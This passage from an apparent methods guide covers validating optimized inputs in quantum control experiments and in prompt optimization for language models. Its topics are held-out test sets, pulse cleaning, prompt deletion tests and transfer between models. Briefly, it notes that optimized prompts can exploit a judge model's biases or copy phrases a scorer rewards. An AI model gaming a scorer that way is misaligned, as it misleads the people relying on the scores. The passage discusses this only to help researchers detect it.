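*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of fabrications caught and the share of real citations accepted. Switching from the usual prompt to the terse one raised it by almost nine points without any search, though this figure excludes the 6% of citations that the model declined to judge with the terse prompt. An optimizer that gained eight points over the usual prompt would therefore have done no better than someone who shortened it.

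### Measuring the goal by a second route

Fresh trials and strong references still rely on the original score. Testing the score itself requires a measurement that the search never used. The most informative measurements distinguish between different ways of reaching the same score.

After a pulse excites pyrazine, a ring-shaped molecule, the molecule drops from one excited state to a lower excited state in about 22 fs. Gordon and colleagues hoped to delay this drop but couldn't tell the two states apart, so they fired a second pulse that ionizes excited molecules and had a genetic algorithm minimize the number of ions at a chosen delay *T*. A low count could mean that the excited molecules had become hard to ionize or that the first pulse had excited fewer molecules.

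They therefore counted ions at other delays. With *T* at 1 picosecond, the shaped pulse gave few ions at delays shorter than *T*, but at much longer delays it gave as many as a transform-limited pulse. The shaped and transform-limited pulses had therefore excited about the same number of molecules, but for a while the second, ionizing pulse couldn't ionize most of those excited by the shaped one. With *T* at 5 picoseconds, the count stayed low even at long delays, so the search had mostly found a pulse that excited fewer molecules. The algorithm had optimized the same kind of score in both cases, but only the first result suggested control over what the molecules did after excitation.

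A stretched pulse also delivers some of its light late, which could delay the ions without any special control. Gordon and colleagues calculated this effect from ordinary rate equations, using the measured pulse shape and constants taken from the transform-limited runs. For *T* = 1 picosecond, they predicted about 80% of the maximum signal at that time but measured about 20%, so late light can't explain the result. The molecules may have been held in a region where ionization takes more energy, but Gordon and colleagues couldn't determine the mechanism and didn't show that the drop between states had slowed.

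Chess offers several independent ways to check an optimized prompt. Lesort and colleagues' optimizers score a move as correct only if it matches the reference solution. A chess engine can evaluate the moves that don't match, some of which may be nearly as good, and short games show whether a prompt tuned on isolated puzzles also helps in play. For essays or advice, the independent check may have to be an expert who reads a sample of replies without knowing which prompt produced them. A second judge model is a weaker check because it can share the biases that let a prompt exploit the first.

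### A protocol for checking citations

Kim and colleagues used GEPA to improve a citation-checking prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, and their protocol is a good model for a small study. They split the citations into a development set and a test set before the search. They made fabricated citations by altering real ones, and made sure no fabrication in one set came from a paper that appeared as a valid citation in the other. Otherwise, an optimizer could have learned a title from one set that helped it on the other.

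GEPA used only the development set, with 200 of its citations for validation. Because its reviser reads individual failures, Kim and colleagues told it to describe them in general terms and forbade it to copy authors' names, titles, citation keys or statistics about the set. They also published the final prompt, so that readers can look for copied details. The results they report come from 831 test citations that the optimizer never used:

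| Prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 | Validation: balanced accuracy | Test: balanced accuracy | Test: fabrications caught | Test: real citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 70.0% | 70.2% | 87.1% | 46.8% |
| Optimized | 80.0% | 76.1% | 74.6% | 22.4% |

The gain fell from 10.0 points in validation to 5.9 on the test set, the kind of loss that selection usually causes. The last two columns show that the optimized prompt wrongly flags far fewer real papers but also misses more fabrications. Suppose a conference checks 1,000 citations, of which 20 are fabricated. The starting prompt would catch about 17 of them and raise 459 false alarms, while the optimized prompt would catch 15 and raise 220. Most organizers would probably prefer the second result, but they couldn't see this tradeoff from balanced accuracy alone.

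The test set rules out a gain that comes only from fitting the development set. But it uses the same definition of a fabricated citation, so it can't show whether that definition is right. In a separate analysis, Kim and colleagues rescored saved answers from 20 citation checkers under a different definition. About 27% of the supposed fabrications in the test set cite real works with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. When they counted flags on these as false accusations, 16 of the 20 checkers changed rank, and a different one came first. This kind of check is inexpensive because it needs no new model calls.

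Kim and colleagues conclude that the small model didn't match Claude Opus 4.7 even with an optimized prompt. Opus caught 90.0% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 20.5% of real citations. They note that they optimized only the small model's prompt and gave Opus the default one. This doesn't weaken their conclusion, since Opus was ahead even without optimization.

### Taking parts away

A winning input often contains features that it doesn't need, and people may build explanations on them. *Control pulse cleaning* removes such features by making them costly during the search. In its simplest form, the score becomes

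cleaned score = *s* − *λc*,

where *s* is the original score, *c* measures how much the pulse contains and *λ* sets the pressure to simplify. Suppose three pulses use 40, 12 and 3 colours and score 100, 97 and 70. With *λ* = 0.2 per colour, the cleaned scores are 92, 94.6 and 69.4, so the search picks the pulse with 12 colours and loses only 3 points of the original score. With *λ* = 4, the scores are −60, 49 and 58, and the pulse with 3 colours wins.

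Lindinger, Weber and colleagues (2005), in *Revealing spectral field features and mechanistic insights by control pulse cleaning*, tested both weak and strong pressure in ionization experiments. For K₂, a molecule of two potassium atoms, they aimed to ionize molecules with one combination of isotopes in preference to another. Weak pressure removed unnecessary colours with little effect on ionization. According to Brif and colleagues, the remaining colours showed which transitions between energy levels took part. For NaK, which contains one sodium and one potassium atom, strong pressure reduced ionization but revealed transitions to particular vibrational states.

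Weak cleaning can refute an explanation. If a feature disappears and the yield stays the same, the pulse didn't need that feature. Strong cleaning is harder to interpret. Brif and colleagues report that the best route to ionization depends on the strength of the cleaning pressure, so the simplified pulse may work differently from the original, and understanding it may not explain how the original works.

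Two other methods address similar questions. *Deciphering optimal control fields* describes searches for pulses that bend carbon dioxide, first using a few easily interpreted variables and then without that restriction. Comparing the two results helped to explain the complicated pulse from the unrestricted search. *Gaining Mechanistic Insight with Control Pulse Slicing* introduces a laboratory tool that can analyse any pulse, optimized or not, without a model of the molecule.

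The equivalent for prompts is to delete clauses and test what remains. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) automates this with *delta debugging*, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. The algorithm splits the text into two pieces and tests whether either produces the same result on its own. If neither does, it tries deleting one piece at a time, and if that fails too, it cuts the text into smaller pieces. It stops when deleting any single remaining piece would change the result.

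They applied the deletion algorithm to worked examples that teach a model to translate programming requests into logical expressions. A deletion counted only if the model gave the same output as it did with the full prompt on two test inputs, and did so again when they repeated the test. Across six models and two randomness settings, the algorithm removed an average of 65% of the text, with runs ranging from 38% to 87%. The models mostly worked without the ordinary prose, but not without the labels and logical statements.

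Two test inputs can't show that the deleted text is useless in general. If a rule matters for 2% of requests, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and the rule will then appear unnecessary. Rare cases are often the reason someone wrote the rule, so a developer should add examples of them before deleting anything. The test can also mislead when two clauses give the same instruction, because deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both may ruin the prompt.

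### Finding the directions that mattered

Cleaning requires new experiments, whereas *principal control analysis* uses the record of pulses that a search has already tried. *Extracting quantum dynamics from genetic learning algorithms through principal control analysis* demonstrates the method on the two vibrations of methanol, using a search that tested 2,720 pulses with about 25 settings each. The useful features may involve many settings at once, so they are hard to find by looking at each setting separately.

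The method first replaces the phases *x*₁, *x*₂, … with the differences between neighbours, *δᵢ* = *xᵢ*₊₁ − *xᵢ*, because adding the same phase to every colour has no effect. It then calculates how the differences vary together across all the pulses tried:

*Cᵢⱼ* = ⟨*δᵢδⱼ*⟩ − ⟨*δᵢ*⟩⟨*δⱼ*⟩,

where the brackets mean an average over the pulses. These numbers form the *covariance matrix*. Its eigenvectors are combinations of settings that varied independently of one another during the search, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along one of these directions.

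Suppose there are only two differences, each with variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, in which both differences change together, has eigenvalue 9, and the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 1. The search has therefore mostly moved along the first direction.

A large movement along a direction doesn't prove that the direction mattered, so the next step is to correlate each pulse's position along each direction with its score. In methanol, the three directions with the largest eigenvalues also had the strongest correlations. Two of the three mattered for each of the two vibrations, with one direction mattering for both.

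The last step projects the best pulse onto the chosen directions and discards the rest. In the two-variable example, if only the first direction correlates with the score, a best pulse of (3, 1) becomes (2, 2). This keeps 80% of its squared length, since 2² + 2² = 8 and 3² + 1² = 10. For methanol, the projection kept 66% of the best pulse for one vibration and 88% for the other. These percentages don't measure how much of the control remained. The simplified pulses had a stronger variation in intensity at about 3 terahertz, close to the difference between the two vibrations' frequencies. Putting them back into the laser and measuring their scores would show whether the discarded parts were unnecessary.

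In a genetic algorithm, a feature can correlate with the score without affecting it, because an early pulse with one good feature also passes its other features to its descendants. Nor does a correlation of zero prove that a direction is irrelevant, as in the second-harmonic test.

The more serious limit is that the analysis can't show whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. If Spanner and Brumer are right that the methanol signal doesn't measure the vibrations, the analysis would still find the same directions, because it uses only the inputs and their scores. Even the variation at 3 terahertz fits both of the earlier explanations. Deletion tests on prompts have the same limit. In Wahi's compliance system, deleting the fixed preamble would probably have lowered the judge's score, so the preamble would have looked essential even though it did nothing for the actual work.

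### Moving the input elsewhere

The best input found may depend on quirks of the sample or model used in the search. Testing it unchanged on a different system can show how general it is, and sometimes gives evidence of how it works.

van der Walle, Milder and colleagues (2009), in *Quantum control experiment reveals solvation-induced decoherence*, did this in the coumarin 6 experiment mentioned earlier. In one solvent, cyclohexane, they optimized a pulse to increase stimulated emission, the light that the dye gives off when other light triggers it, and then they reused the result in other solvents. Its advantage shrank as viscosity rose, and the trend followed the dephasing time, which is how long the parts of the molecule's quantum state keep a steady phase relation.

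van der Walle and colleagues conclude that the surroundings limit how much control is possible. The link with dephasing time supports them, but reusing a pulse can't by itself separate a lower limit from a poor fit, since each solvent might have a different best pulse. A new search in a viscous solvent can help: if it restores the full advantage, the old pulse fitted badly, and if it doesn't, the surroundings are more likely to be the cause.

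A prompt optimized for one model can raise or lower another model's score. Lesort and colleagues tested 49 such transfers in chess, of which 31 improved the score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested every pairing of 11 models on judging whether one text follows from another. Prompts tuned for one model lowered the second model's accuracy by an average of 1.4% compared with its own baseline, and about 90% of individual answers stayed the same.

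Even when gains transfer to another model, they usually shrink. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) describes prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks. On Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, most still beat the starting prompts, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse. In *APO-DD* (2026), the task was to separate the conversations in a busy chat. One group of optimized systems consistently improved results with Qwen3.5-9B but fell below the starting prompt in most tests with Gemma-4-12B. Another group beat the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B in every case but one, where the optimized system was identical to the starting one.

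The best evidence for transfer comes from *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), which covers questions about images. On Qwen3.5-4B, prompts tuned on three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt TextGrad tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself. The transferred prompts scored between 71.5% and 73.1%, while the prompt that the paper's method tuned for Qwen3.5-4B scored 75.0%. A prompt tuned on another model can therefore beat one that a weaker optimizer tuned on the target model, but tuning for the target model still helps.

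These results fit the idea that part of an optimized prompt describes the task, which helps many models, while the rest corrects tendencies specific to one model. Failure to transfer doesn't make the original gain false, and it may not matter to a developer who will only use one model. Anyone who changes models should test the old prompt against a plain one before keeping it. If the same scorer is used for both models, successful transfer doesn't prove that the work is better, because any model that copies a phrase the scorer rewards can earn the extra points.

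### What to report

A report on a closed-loop search should state at least the following:

- how many trials the search used, what counted as one trial, and how many measurements or model calls each took;
- how many complete searches the researchers ran, and the results of all of them, including failures;
- the rule that selected the winner, and whether they fixed it before looking at the results;
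- the reference input, who or what designed it, its energy or search budget, and its score as well as the winner's;
- which samples or questions stayed untouched until the end, and how many times anyone used them;
- the independent measure of the goal, with its result even if it disagrees with the score, or a plain statement that there was none.
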